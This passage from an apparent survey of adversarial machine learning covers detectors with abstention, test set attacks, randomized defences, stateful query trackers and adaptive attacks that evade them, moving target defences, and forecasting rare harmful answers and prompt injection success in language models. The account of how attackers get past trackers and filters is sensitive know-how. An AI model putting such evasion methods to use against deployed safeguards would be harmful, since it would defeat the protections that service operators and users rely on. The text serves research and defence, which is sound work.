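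To see why this works, suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to reach x̂. The search can always find an accepted input, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search might find some other input x′ instead, but

distance(x, x′) ≤ distance(x, x̂) + distance(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector is robust at radius ε, so any label it gives at x′ is correct. The new classifier therefore correctly labels inputs changed by up to ε/2. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

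The classifier is impractical because searching every image within ε/2 is not feasible for a neural network. But it needs no additional training data, and Tramèr's argument depends on this. Robust classifiers seemed to be limited by data rather than computing time, as in the theorem of Schmidt and colleagues, so a slow classifier far better than any known one would be just as surprising as a fast one. Later records on CIFAR-10 did use more computation, but they used it to train on more synthetic images, whereas the classifier in Tramèr's proof needs extra computation only when it classifies an image.

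The reverse also holds. A classifier that is robust at radius ε/2 can serve as a detector at radius ε if it rejects any input that has a differently labelled input within ε/2. Suppose an attacker moves x by ε and the detector accepts the result with a wrong label. Every point within ε/2 of the altered input must then have that wrong label, including the point halfway back to x, so the classifier was not robust at ε/2. The detector also rejects clean inputs that lie close to a decision boundary, so its accuracy without an attack falls to the original classifier's robust accuracy.

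### What published detectors were claiming

The theorem allows a quick check of any claimed detector by comparing its result at radius ε with that of the best known classifier at ε/2. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claim implied a classifier far better than any known at the time. The table gives some examples.

| Detector | Images | Claimed radius | Claimed robust accuracy with abstention | Best classifier at half the radius |
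|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghuram and colleagues (2021) | MNIST | ℓ2, 8.9 | At least 74% | 0% |
| Raghuram and colleagues (2021) | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 4.0 | At least 56% | 10% |
| Miller and colleagues (2019) | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 2.9 | At least 75% | 30% |
| Lee and colleagues (2018) | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 20/255 | At least 81% | 59% |
| Roth and colleagues (2019) | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | At least 66% | 79% |

Most of the detectors' designers had not reported this measure, so Tramèr estimated it by adding up the failure rates and subtracting the total from 100%. In the second row, the detector mislabelled 5% of clean images, rejected up to 20% of them and missed up to 19% of attacks, which leaves at least 56%. The claim in the first row cannot be right, because a change of 8.9 is larger than the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could replace one digit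 with another.

These comparisons do not prove that the other claims are false, but inadequate testing is a more likely explanation for them than 12 unnoticed breakthroughs. Most of the designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and adaptive attacks later broke several of them. The claim in the last row passes the check, but a detector can be weaker than reported even when its result is plausible.

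Results with mathematical guarantees fit the factor of two closely. One classifier had a guaranteed robust accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at radius 4/255, and a separately developed detector had 37% at 8/255. When both radii were doubled, the figures fell to 33% and 32%. Tramèr considers this a weaker test, because extra computation can clearly help prove that a classifier is robust.

Abstention therefore does not remove the limits that classifiers face. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. The same limit applies to detectors if the attacker can change each feature by 0.12 instead of 0.06. (Tramèr's text gives half the original radius, but the theorem implies twice.) The need for more training data also applies to detectors.

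A factor of two can still be valuable, and an efficient detector may exist even when the matching classifier is too slow to use. The theorem also requires a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so it does not cover sticker attacks whose size is measured by the number of neighbouring pixels covered. Nor does it apply to the bird-or-bicycle contest, which set attackers no distance limit.

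### Training a network to lose confidence

Standard adversarial training trains a network to give a confident, correct answer on every altered image. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) suspected that this is why the protection often fails for alterations just larger than those used in training. A network cannot sensibly stay confident in one label however far an image is altered, because the image eventually becomes something else, but it could remain unsure everywhere far from the data.

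Their method, CCAT, trains the network on half clean and half altered images. The target for a clean image is full confidence in the correct label. For an image altered by δ, the target mixes that label with equal probabilities for all K classes:

target = λ · (correct label) + (1 − λ) · (1/K for each class)

λ = (1 − ‖δ‖∞/ε)¹⁰

λ falls quickly as the change to the image grows and reaches zero at the full radius, where the network should give every class the same probability. With ten classes, the target probability of the correct label is 41% after a change of a tenth of the radius and about 10% after half. In use, the system rejects inputs when the network's confidence is below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues set this threshold so that the system rejected at most 1% of the clean images that the network labelled correctly.

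Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) can provably avoid a conflict between accuracy and robustness. Suppose a task has just two possible inputs, exactly ε apart, with different labels, and one of them occurs 30% of the time. Ordinary adversarial training requires confidence in both labels at the same point, so it mislabels at least 30% of inputs. CCAT requires only low confidence on altered inputs, so it can label both clean inputs correctly.

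They wrote attacks that looked for the wrong answer with the highest confidence, then kept the worst result for each image over seven attacks and many restarts. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for similar small networks. Every network except the one in the first row could abstain, and the rates cover only inputs that could pass the threshold.

| Test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | CCAT |
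|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, no abstention | 8.3 | 16.6 | 10.1 |
| Clean images | 7.4 | 15.5 | 6.7 |
| ℓ∞ changes up to 0.03, as in training | 100.0 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| ℓ∞ changes up to 0.06 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| ℓ2 changes up to 2 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| Any change to a 3-pixel border | 96.7 | 78.7 | 66.1 |
| Common corruptions | 12.3 | 16.2 | 8.5 |

CCAT did slightly worse than adversarial training against the attack used in training. A larger TRADES network did much better than either, with an error rate of 43.5%. CCAT's advantages were its accuracy on clean images and its resistance to some attacks it had not trained on. It also rejected every image an attacker built from random noise, while the adversarially trained network accepted 75% of them.

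CCAT's results pass Tramèr's check. Its robust accuracy with abstention was roughly 47% for ℓ2 changes of up to 2, which implies a classifier with 47% robust accuracy at radius 1. The best classifiers in Tramèr's comparison had 66% at radius 0.85 and 36% at radius 1.35, so this is about what one would expect from a good classifier.

The measured error rates are still lower bounds, and there are signs that the true rates may be higher. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, the best single attack on CCAT produced an error rate of 23.6%, but all the attacks together produced 39.1%. For the adversarially trained network, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. When each attack finds different errors, another attack may well find more. Stutz and colleagues also correctly treat these numbers as evidence that CCAT is harder to attack.

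### A guarantee for any test input

Goldwasser and colleagues offer a proof instead of experiments. Their attacker may choose any inputs, but the learner sees the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before deciding which to reject. The learner needs the whole batch because a model that judges each input alone cannot stop an attacker who finds one input that the model accepts and misclassifies, then repeats it.

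The Rejectron algorithm first trains a classifier h in the usual way. It then looks for a second classifier that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs. It is impossible to tell from the training data which classifier is right on those inputs, so Rejectron rejects them. It repeats the search until no such classifier disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, counting only disagreements on inputs it has not yet rejected.

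The proof assumes that the true labelling rule is one of the classifiers Rejectron can consider. The true rule agrees with h on the training examples, so it is always a possible rival. If no rival disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the test inputs, the true rule doesn't either, so at most that share receives a wrong answer. Rejectron also never rejects a training example, so it is unlikely to reject many new inputs from the same distribution.

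With n training examples and n test inputs, both the share of wrong answers and the share of unaltered inputs that Rejectron would reject are, with probability at least 1 − δ, no greater than

√( (2d/n) · log₂ 2n ) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the set of possible classifiers is. It is the largest number of points that the classifiers can label in every possible way. For d = 10 and n = 100,000, the limit is about 6%, with 99% confidence. The paper also proves that some tasks require error and rejection of the order of √(d/n), so no method can improve greatly on this rate in general.

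The guarantee holds against an attacker who knows the training data, the classifier and the method, which makes it far stronger than any result for small perturbations described so far. But it is of little use for modern networks. With 50,000 training examples, as in CIFAR-10, the limit exceeds 100% once d is above about 1,500, and networks with millions of parameters normally have a much higher d.

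The guarantee also relies on two other assumptions that may fail in practice. The first is that the labelling rule stays the same between training and use, so a change such as a new law on forbidden images would invalidate the guarantee. The second is that at least one classifier in the set makes no errors. If the best one is wrong on 1% of inputs, no method can guarantee that both errors and rejections stay below about 3.5%.

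### The cost of abstaining

Each of these results counts abstaining on an attacker's input as a success. That is reasonable when the attacker sent the input and wants a wrong answer, as with a forged document. But if the attacker has altered someone else's input, abstaining denies that person an answer, and an attacker who only wants to disrupt the service has succeeded.

Goldwasser and colleagues limit the damage with a simple inequality:

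share rejected under attack ≤ share rejected without the attack + share of inputs altered

If a system would normally reject 2% of a batch and an attacker alters 30% of it, the system may reject up to 32%. No useful defence can promise to reject much less, because it may have no way to recover the right answers for the altered inputs. An attacker can also overload the people who check rejected inputs. A service that receives a million images a day and rejects 1% sends 10,000 to its reviewers. If an attacker submits 100,000 meaningless images and the service rejects them all, the reviewers will have eleven times as much work.

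Abstaining also helps only if the system can do something safe instead. Brown and colleagues mention a home assistant that can ask its owner when it cannot determine who a message is for. But a car whose vision system cannot determine whether someone is on the road still has to brake or drive on.

A model that can abstain will also refuse to answer some honest users. The bird-or-bicycle contest would have let a model reject up to a fifth of ordinary photographs. In an experiment by Goldwasser and colleagues, SelectiveNet reached an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary handwritten letters but rejected 21% of them, while a simpler network that answered every time had an error rate of 1.3%. Rejecting more inputs does not necessarily add much protection. When Stutz and colleagues allowed CCAT to reject 2% or 5% of correctly labelled clean images instead of 1%, its robustness improved only slightly.

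A model that can refuse to answer may do so more often for people who are rare in its training data, because their inputs differ from most of the examples it learned from. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this could spare them harmful mistakes, but could also deny them correct answers and give developers an excuse not to collect more representative data.

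## Why one repeatable error can be enough for an attacker

A model that can abstain gives fewer wrong answers, but an attacker who can repeat an input needs only one. In *A Research Agenda*, Goodfellow calculates how much harm such an attacker can do with the test set attack, which repeats the first ordinary input that the model gets wrong.

Finding the first mistake takes no expertise. Gilmer and colleagues, who described the attack in 2018, searched Twitter for people who had fooled Not Hotdog, a phone app for checking whether a photograph shows a hot dog. Users had fooled it with photographs of things such as a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

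### The arithmetic of a repeated mistake

Suppose a model always gives the same answer to the same input and is wrong on a share r of ordinary inputs. An attacker who picks ordinary inputs at random needs 1/r attempts on average to find a mistake. If the attacker can send m inputs in total and spends the rest on repeating that mistake, the model's error rate is about

(m − 1/r)/m

Goodfellow considers a CIFAR-10 classifier with an ordinary error rate of 2% and an attacker who sends it 10,000 inputs, the size of the test set. The attacker finds a mistake after about 50 attempts and repeats it for the remaining 9,950, so the error rate under attack is about 99.5%. Halving the ordinary error rate to 1% lowers this only to about 99.0%. For any ordinary error rate above zero, the error rate under attack approaches 100% as the number of inputs grows.

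According to this formula, holding the error rate under attack to 5% requires an r of about 10⁻⁴. That is too optimistic, because the formula treats every search as if it took the average time, and many searches are shorter. The attacker's t-th input is an error if a mistake has turned up by then, which has probability 1 − (1 − r)ᵗ. Averaging this over all m inputs gives the exact expected error rate:

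1 − (1 − r)(1 − (1 − r)ᵐ)/(rm)

For r = 0.02 the answer is still 99.5%, but for r = 10⁻⁴ it is 37%. To hold the error rate to 5%, r must be about 10⁻⁵, or one mistake in 100,000 ordinary inputs.

Such a low error rate may be impossible on many tasks. Even the best possible classifier makes some mistakes when the input does not determine the label, as with a blurred photograph that could show a cat or a dog. The rate of these mistakes is called the irreducible error, or Bayes error. Goodfellow knows of no good way to estimate it for CIFAR-10 but believes it is well above 10⁻⁴ for many tasks. His point is weaker if the attacker needs a mistake that everyone would recognise, because ambiguous images are then of little use.

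An attacker who needs one particular wrong answer has to search longer. As a rough estimate, Goodfellow divides r by the number of classes. With ten classes, the search in his example would take 500 attempts instead of 50, and the error rate would still be about 95%. In speech recognition, where every possible sentence is a separate answer, the attack is not very effective.

### Why robust training and abstention leave the problem in place

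Adversarial training can make the test set attack easier, because it usually raises the error rate on unaltered inputs. At the error rates RobustBench lists for CIFAR-10, the attacker needs about 19 attempts to find a mistake by the ordinarily trained network and only 8 to find one by the network of Mądry and colleagues.

If the attacker can also alter images, adversarial training lengthens the search only slightly. One attempt is enough against the ordinary network, which has no robust accuracy, and about four against the record network of 2024. Either network then fails every time the attacker reuses the image that fooled it. A mathematical guarantee of robustness doesn't prevent this, because it offers no protection for inputs the network already gets wrong.

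Gilmer and colleagues disagree with Goodfellow about whether lower test error is a defence. The answer depends on how many attempts the attacker has. If the attacker has ten attempts, reducing the error rate from 2% to 0.2% cuts the chance of finding a mistake from 18% to 2%. With 10,000 attempts, the attacker will almost certainly find one at either error rate.

If the model can abstain, r becomes the share of inputs that receive a wrong answer. For model B in the earlier example, abstaining below 75% confidence lowers r from 10% to 1.6%. This lengthens the attacker's search from 10 attempts to about 63, but the error rate over 10,000 inputs falls only from 99.9% to 99.4%, because the attacker can still repeat any error that abstention doesn't remove.

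### Models that answer at random

Goodfellow's 2018 list of safer models included one with some randomness, but his later paper shows that randomness may achieve little. Suppose the model draws each answer from fixed probabilities that depend on the input. If the most likely answer to some input is wrong, the right answer is less likely than this wrong answer, and the two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. The right answer therefore has a probability below one half, so an attacker who keeps sending this input gets an error more than half the time.

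Randomness complicates the search because a mistake that appears once may not recur. The attacker has to send promising inputs several times, estimate how often the model gets each one wrong, and decide when to stop looking for a better one. The argument is also weaker for an attacker who needs a particular wrong answer. With ten classes, the most likely answer can have a probability only slightly above 10%. But Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker can often construct an input that fools a model under many random choices, and such an input usually works under new ones too.

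*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows that randomness can even help an attacker who needs only one success. If a randomized model is right about an input with probability p each time, it is right N times in a row with probability pᴺ. For p = 0.99 and N = 100, that is 37%, so the attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success.

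Suppose the developer of a randomized model fixes its random choices in advance. If the model was right 99% of the time on each of 100 inputs, the fixed version is wrong on one of them on average, and resending any of the others gives the same correct answer. But an attacker who finds an input that the fixed version gets wrong can reuse it and succeed every time, whereas the random version failed on each input only 1% of the time. Randomness therefore helps an attacker who needs only one success, such as getting malicious software past a filter once, but hinders one who needs a steady supply of errors.

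Lucas and colleagues measured the disadvantage on CIFAR-10 with randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an image. When the system drew new noise for each query, its accuracy fell as the attacker resubmitted the same images, even with the usual 100 copies per vote. With fixed noise, accuracy stayed the same.

They also claim that making a defence deterministic does not reduce its robustness to PGD. Their evidence for smoothing supports this, but fixing the noise in DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image generator, reduced robust accuracy from 88% to 67%. Rotating through three noise patterns restored the lost accuracy, so DiffPure needs only a little variation.

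### Remembering every input

Goodfellow describes a deliberately simple defence to show that a changing model can do better than any fixed one. The model stores every input it receives and abstains if the same input is sent again. An attacker who repeats an input that caused an error gets only abstentions after the first error, while an attacker who keeps sending new ordinary inputs gets errors at the ordinary rate r. With r = 0.02, the error rate under attack is at most about 2% instead of 99.5%.

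Honest senders often repeat themselves, so the defence does not suit a spam filter that treats every abstention as spam. If a company sends the same announcement to 1,000 customers and each customer's mail program queries the filter, the filter classifies the first copy and abstains on the other 999, which are then treated as spam. This problem doesn't show up in benchmarks because their test sets contain hardly any duplicates.

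The model could instead answer repeated inputs at random. An attacker who needs a particular one of k possible answers would then succeed only 1/k of the time, but honest users who sent a repeated input would also get random answers.

An attacker with full access to the model can defeat the defence by testing inputs on a private copy, collecting 10,000 different mistakes and sending each one once, for an error rate of 100%. If r = 0.02, finding them takes about 500,000 ordinary inputs. Even without a copy, an attacker can change a known mistake slightly so that it no longer matches the stored version, and the defender then has to reject approximate matches as well. Goodfellow considers the defence impractical and leaves these further attacks and defences to later work.

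### A guarded door and a fake-media detector

Whether an attacker can find a first mistake depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. At Goodfellow's guarded door, a disguised intruder has to fool a face-recognition camera. Suppose that each attempt has a 2% chance of success and each failure a 10% chance of arrest, independently of the others. The intruder then gets in before being arrested about 17% of the time. If the chance of success per attempt falls to 0.2%, that figure drops to about 2%, so a lower error rate is a deterrent in this setting.

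If the intruders can test disguises on their own copy of the system, a lower error rate only makes it harder to recruit someone with both a suitable face and the skills for the job. Goodfellow calls this a mitigating factor, not a complete defence.

His contrasting example is a detector of fake images and videos. Someone who wants to damage a political cause can safely upload fakes from anonymous accounts to see which ones the detector flags. If the detector misses 1% of fakes, an attacker who uploads 300 has a 95% chance that at least one passes. Which one passes hardly matters, because many different images would do the same damage. The attacker can then spread that image widely, and the detector's failure to flag it makes it more credible than if no detector existed.

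Remembering past inputs would not stop an attacker who needs the detector to approve only one image. Knowing that the detector correctly classifies 99% of randomly chosen images would not help much either, since the public may mostly see the one that got through.

### Transfer as reuse across models

An attacker can also reuse a mistake on a different model. Goodfellow illustrates this in his lecture with two simple classifiers that distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifiers were trained on separate sets of digits but learned similar weights, so similar changes fool both. Adversarial examples often transfer even between quite different kinds of model, such as support vector machines and decision trees.

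Attackers who train a substitute on their own data rely partly on luck. If they can query the target, they can improve their chances by training the substitute to imitate the target's answers, which moves its decision boundary closer to the target's. With either method, attackers do most of the search on their own computers, where failed attempts take little effort and the defender can't see them. If a third of the resulting inputs work on the target, an attacker needs to try about three of them on it to find a repeatable mistake.

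Transfer also weakens the defence that remembers inputs. If an attacker prepares 10,000 different images and a third of them transfer, the model's error rate on those images is about 33%, even though none is repeated. The same images may also work on other companies' models, as many prompt injections did in Dziemian and colleagues' competition.

### Tracking queries

Without a good substitute, an attacker who wants to alter a particular image has to experiment on the target. The attacker usually sends many slightly different versions of the image, sometimes tens of thousands, and uses the answers to decide what to try next. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed looking for this pattern instead of judging each image alone.

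Chen and colleagues' system stores a compressed description of every image an account has sent. When a new image arrives, the system calculates its average distance to the most similar earlier images and flags the account if that distance is too small. They set the threshold so that the system would flag 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training images if someone sent them in random order. At that rate, a service that received a million images a day from honest users would flag about 1,000 of them.

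An attacker can evade the system by spreading queries over several accounts, though Chen and colleagues assume that each account costs something to create. The system also cannot detect an attacker who develops the input on a substitute model, since that attacker sends no experimental queries. Chen and colleagues suggest adding a form of adversarial training to defend against attacks that use a substitute. *Blacklight* (2020) addresses the use of multiple accounts by keeping one record for all users and refusing any query that is too similar to an earlier one.

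*Blacklight* reported that none of the attacks it tested succeeded, but those attacks did not take full advantage of the defence's own behaviour. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) noticed that each refusal or ban reveals something about how the system measures similarity, and they built adaptive attacks that use this information to keep later queries from looking too similar. The best of these attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time on several datasets against four trackers, including *Blacklight* and the one by Chen and colleagues.

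A defender could respond by counting less similar queries as suspicious, but this would flag more honest users. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derive a limit on detection. Let α be the share of honest queries that the tracker flags, M the average distance between two natural images, and δ the random change that the attacker adds to an image. Then

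detection rate ≤ P( ‖δ‖ ≤ c·M/(1 − α) )

Here c is at least 1 and measures how unevenly the tracker's stored descriptions reflect distances between images. Lowering α lowers the limit on detection. But c·M/(1 − α) is never less than M, so the theorem restricts detection only when the attacker's changes are often larger than the average distance between two unrelated images, and most attacks make much smaller changes.

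Hooda and colleagues provide better evidence for the trade-off. They tested *Blacklight* and another tracker on samples of up to a million images. Detecting more attack queries always meant flagging more honest ones, and the trade-off worsened as the attacker's queries became more varied.

*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes both the false alarms and the weakness against adaptive attacks to comparing individual queries. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) look at sequences of queries instead. Their system collects similar queries, using hidden randomness to make the similarity check harder to predict, then tests whether the model's confidence in its original answer follows a pattern over time. An attacker uses earlier results to choose each query, so the confidence tends to drift. Successive stills from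 a security camera also look alike but should not produce this drift.

They mixed the queries from five attacks with ordinary dataset images and camera stills. The table gives average percentages.

| Tracker | CIFAR-10, attack queries detected | CIFAR-10, false alarms | ImageNet, attack queries detected | ImageNet, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Blacklight*, recommended settings | 97 | 31 | 91 | 42 |
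| *Blacklight*, tuned | 67 | 0 | 54 | 0 |
| Lee and colleagues | 100 | 0 | 100 | 6 |

Most of *Blacklight*'s false alarms came from the camera stills, so its false alarm rate would be lower on a service that receives few similar images. The paper also defines this rate inconsistently, as a share of honest queries in one place and of flagged queries in another, which makes the 6% hard to apply to a real service.

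Lee and colleagues report that their system withstands the adaptive attack of Feng and colleagues. But that attack targets the similarity check, so it does not test the second stage. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) argues that only a properly adaptive attacker can reliably reveal how a tracker trades robustness against accuracy.

None of these trackers is well suited to stopping the search in a test set attack. With r = 0.02, the attacker finds a mistake after about 50 unrelated photographs, which look like honest traffic. A tracker could notice the repeats that follow, but the second stage of Lee and colleagues' system might dismiss even these repeats, because a model that always gives the same answer with the same confidence shows no drift.

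### Models that change after deployment

Goodfellow concludes that a secure model will have to keep changing while it is in use, so that attackers cannot keep using a mistake they have found. Computer security calls this moving target defence. The exact formula for the test set attack also shows how often the model must change, if m is now the number of queries the attacker makes between changes. For r = 0.02, a model that changes every 10,000 queries still has an error rate of 99.5%. Changing every 100 queries lowers it to 57%, and every 10 queries to 10%. Goodfellow therefore suggests limiting how many queries each user may send, so that attackers cannot find mistakes faster than the changes remove them.

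These figures assume that an old mistake is no more likely than any other input to fool the new model, which is doubtful because adversarial examples can transfer between models. All versions must also be accurate, so their decision boundaries cannot vary far from the true one. Goodfellow suggests having the model abstain near the boundary and asking people to label suspicious inputs.

*Morphence-2.0* (2022), built specifically against repeated attacks, answers from a pool of models and replaces the whole pool after a set number of queries. The size and variety of the pool matter. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) warns that if there are only a few models, such as three to six, an attacker may construct one input that fools them all. It proposes that each device generate its own models instead. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive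 Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) applies the same general idea outside image recognition, to the monitoring of power grids.

In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such (2023) present what they describe as the first evaluation of several such defences. Some could change their answer to the same file at any time, while others kept it until a condition was met, such as a limit on queries. With either kind, the attacker can't be certain that a mistake will work again.

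Changing the target model did not stop attacks from transferring to it. Rashid and Such trained a varied set of substitute models, kept only the altered malware that fooled enough of them, and sent it to the target. This and other attacks often got past the defences on both Android and Windows, even though the simulated attackers did not know that the target was changing. In some cases, 100 or fewer queries were enough to train useful substitutes. Goodfellow had expected something like this. He thought a changing model might bring no measurable benefit until developers combined it with other safeguards, because an attacker can succeed if any one of them is missing.

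## How much work it takes to find a failure

Changing a deployed model helps most when attackers need a long time to find each new error. In his 2018 lecture, Goodfellow treated making errors hard to find as a separate goal. Given two models with the same number of errors, he would choose the one whose errors are harder to find. The difficulty depends on both the model and how the attacker searches.

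### Success after many attempts

The simplest attacker just keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 0.1% after one attempt, 9.5% after 100 and 99.995% after 10,000. A developer who reports that 99.9% of attacks fail is therefore reporting the risk from an attacker who tries only once.

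Real success rates can rise much more slowly, because a model may be vulnerable on only some requests. Suppose an attacker picks one forbidden request at random and keeps repeating it. The table compares three hypothetical models, each with a 0.1% chance that the attacker's first attempt succeeds.

| How vulnerability varies between requests | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
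| Every request works 0.1% of the time | 0.1% | 9.5% | 99.995% |
| A tenth of requests work 1% of the time, the rest never | 0.1% | 6.3% | 10% |
| One request in 1,000 always works, the rest never | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A test that tries each request once cannot distinguish between these models. The differences matter to an attacker who needs one particular answer, but an attacker who will accept any forbidden answer and picks a new request at random each time has a 0.1% chance of success per attempt against each of the three models.

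Few published results give attack success rates by number of attempts. One exception is a 2026 report in Schneier on Security that prompt injection against Claude Opus 5 had a 2.0% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to work, each would have about a 0.13% chance of success, and the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be 74%. But if 2% of the test scenarios were easy to attack and the rest impossible, the chance would still be 2% after 1,000 attempts. Results for several numbers of attempts would help distinguish these cases.

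### Forecasting failures too rare for a test

Developers usually test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures at that scale from much smaller tests.

They start from the fact that a language model can answer the same query differently each time. A query that gets a refusal in a test may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability, p. If an attacker sends k queries once each, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

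1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

The probability of at least one harmful answer across many queries can be high even if each query is very unlikely to produce one. If every query has a 0.001% chance of producing a harmful answer, 500,000 queries will produce at least one with 99.3% probability. In practice, much of the risk often comes from the few queries most likely to fail, and a small test probably won't include the worst of them.

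To estimate how high p gets in a larger set, Jones and colleagues convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, suggests that for high scores

log(share of queries with a score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the straight line to rarer queries. Suppose that one query in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and on the fitted line it shrinks by another third each time the queries become ten times rarer. The worst query in 10,000 should then have a p of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

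Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest p among 90,000, the share rose to 86%. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

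The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were off by at most one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 or so, a factor of roughly 3,000. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword, the method correctly predicted whether the highest p would exceed one half 75% of the time.

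The forecasts can also help a tester decide how to search. Jones and colleagues compared a cheap model and an expensive one as generators of test queries, with the same budget for each. The forecasts correctly predicted which model would find the more dangerous query 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that did better more often. When the two results differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

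These experiments extrapolate by at most three orders of magnitude, so a forecast for billions of queries would rely on the line staying straight well beyond the tested range. They also assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. An attacker who chooses each query based on the last answer violates this assumption, so the method is better at forecasting the failures that large numbers of users will come across than those a skilled attacker will find.

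### The share of nearby inputs that fail

The same idea applies to small changes to an image. Robust accuracy counts an image as a failure if even one allowed change fools the model. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, instead measure what share of the changes do:

failure share = P( f(x + δ) ≠ y ), for a random change δ of size at most ε

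"A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness" argues that most applications can accept some risk, so a developer needs to know how common failures are, not just whether one exists. When only a tiny share of inputs cause failures, estimating that share by random sampling takes too long, so the paper uses a method called multi-level splitting. The method starts with 10,000 random inputs and scores each by how close the network is to making a mistake on it. It keeps the tenth that are closest, copies them until there are 10,000 again, and moves each copy around at random without letting its score fall below the new minimum. It then repeats the process until it reaches mistakes. If that takes eight rounds, the share of inputs that cause failures is about 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million.

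Webb and colleagues compared random sampling with splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. They checked 500 requirements, of which an exact method had shown that the network could violate 172. Splitting found a violation for all 172, while random sampling found none for 8 of them, even with ten billion samples per requirement. Random sampling took about three minutes per requirement, and splitting typically took about three seconds. Splitting was faster because it used the network's scores to tell which inputs were getting closer to a mistake.

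Splitting is harder to apply to language models because text consists of separate words, which cannot be changed by small amounts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) therefore adapts the method to search a model's internal activity. The paper suggests using the resulting probabilities as inputs to the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, train models to keep the failure share within a set tolerance. An image counts as probabilistically robust at tolerance ρ if at most a share ρ of the allowed changes make the model wrong. Their method tries random changes to each training image and trains the model on the changes that produce the highest loss. The table gives percentage accuracies on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value.

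| Training | Unaltered images | Images that withstand at least 99% of random changes | Images under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

The new method scored best of the three on the probabilistic measure and lost almost no standard accuracy, but it did no better than ordinary training under a directed search. Lowering ρ improved accuracy under attack but reduced standard accuracy.

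The two measures can differ so much because random changes hardly move an image towards a flat boundary. A CIFAR-10 image only 0.042 from the boundary withstands 99% of random changes of ℓ2 length up to 1, and one 0.086 away withstands all but one in a million. An image has to be at least 1 away to withstand every such change. For two classes with Gaussian features, Robey and colleagues prove that as the number of dimensions grows, the lowest achievable probabilistic error approaches the lowest ordinary error for any fixed ρ above zero, but not for ρ = 0.

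Webb and colleagues describe adversarial training as too conservative because it gives so much weight to a few rare changes to the input. This criticism is fair when changes happen by chance, as with camera noise, but an attacker looks for exactly those rare changes. Goodfellow's example of errors with zero volume is the extreme case. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that against an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest error may matter more than how common errors are.

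### Defences that only obstruct the search

Goodfellow describes gradient masking as denying the attacker a useful gradient without making the decision boundary secure. Rounding a network's confidence to 0 or 1 has this effect, and was one of the tricks that stopped the pixel attacks in the bird-or-bicycle warm-up. After rounding, a tiny change to a pixel leaves the output the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD cannot use it to find an attack. But any image that fooled the network before rounding still fools it, and an attacker can find such an image by attacking a similar network that does not round its outputs.

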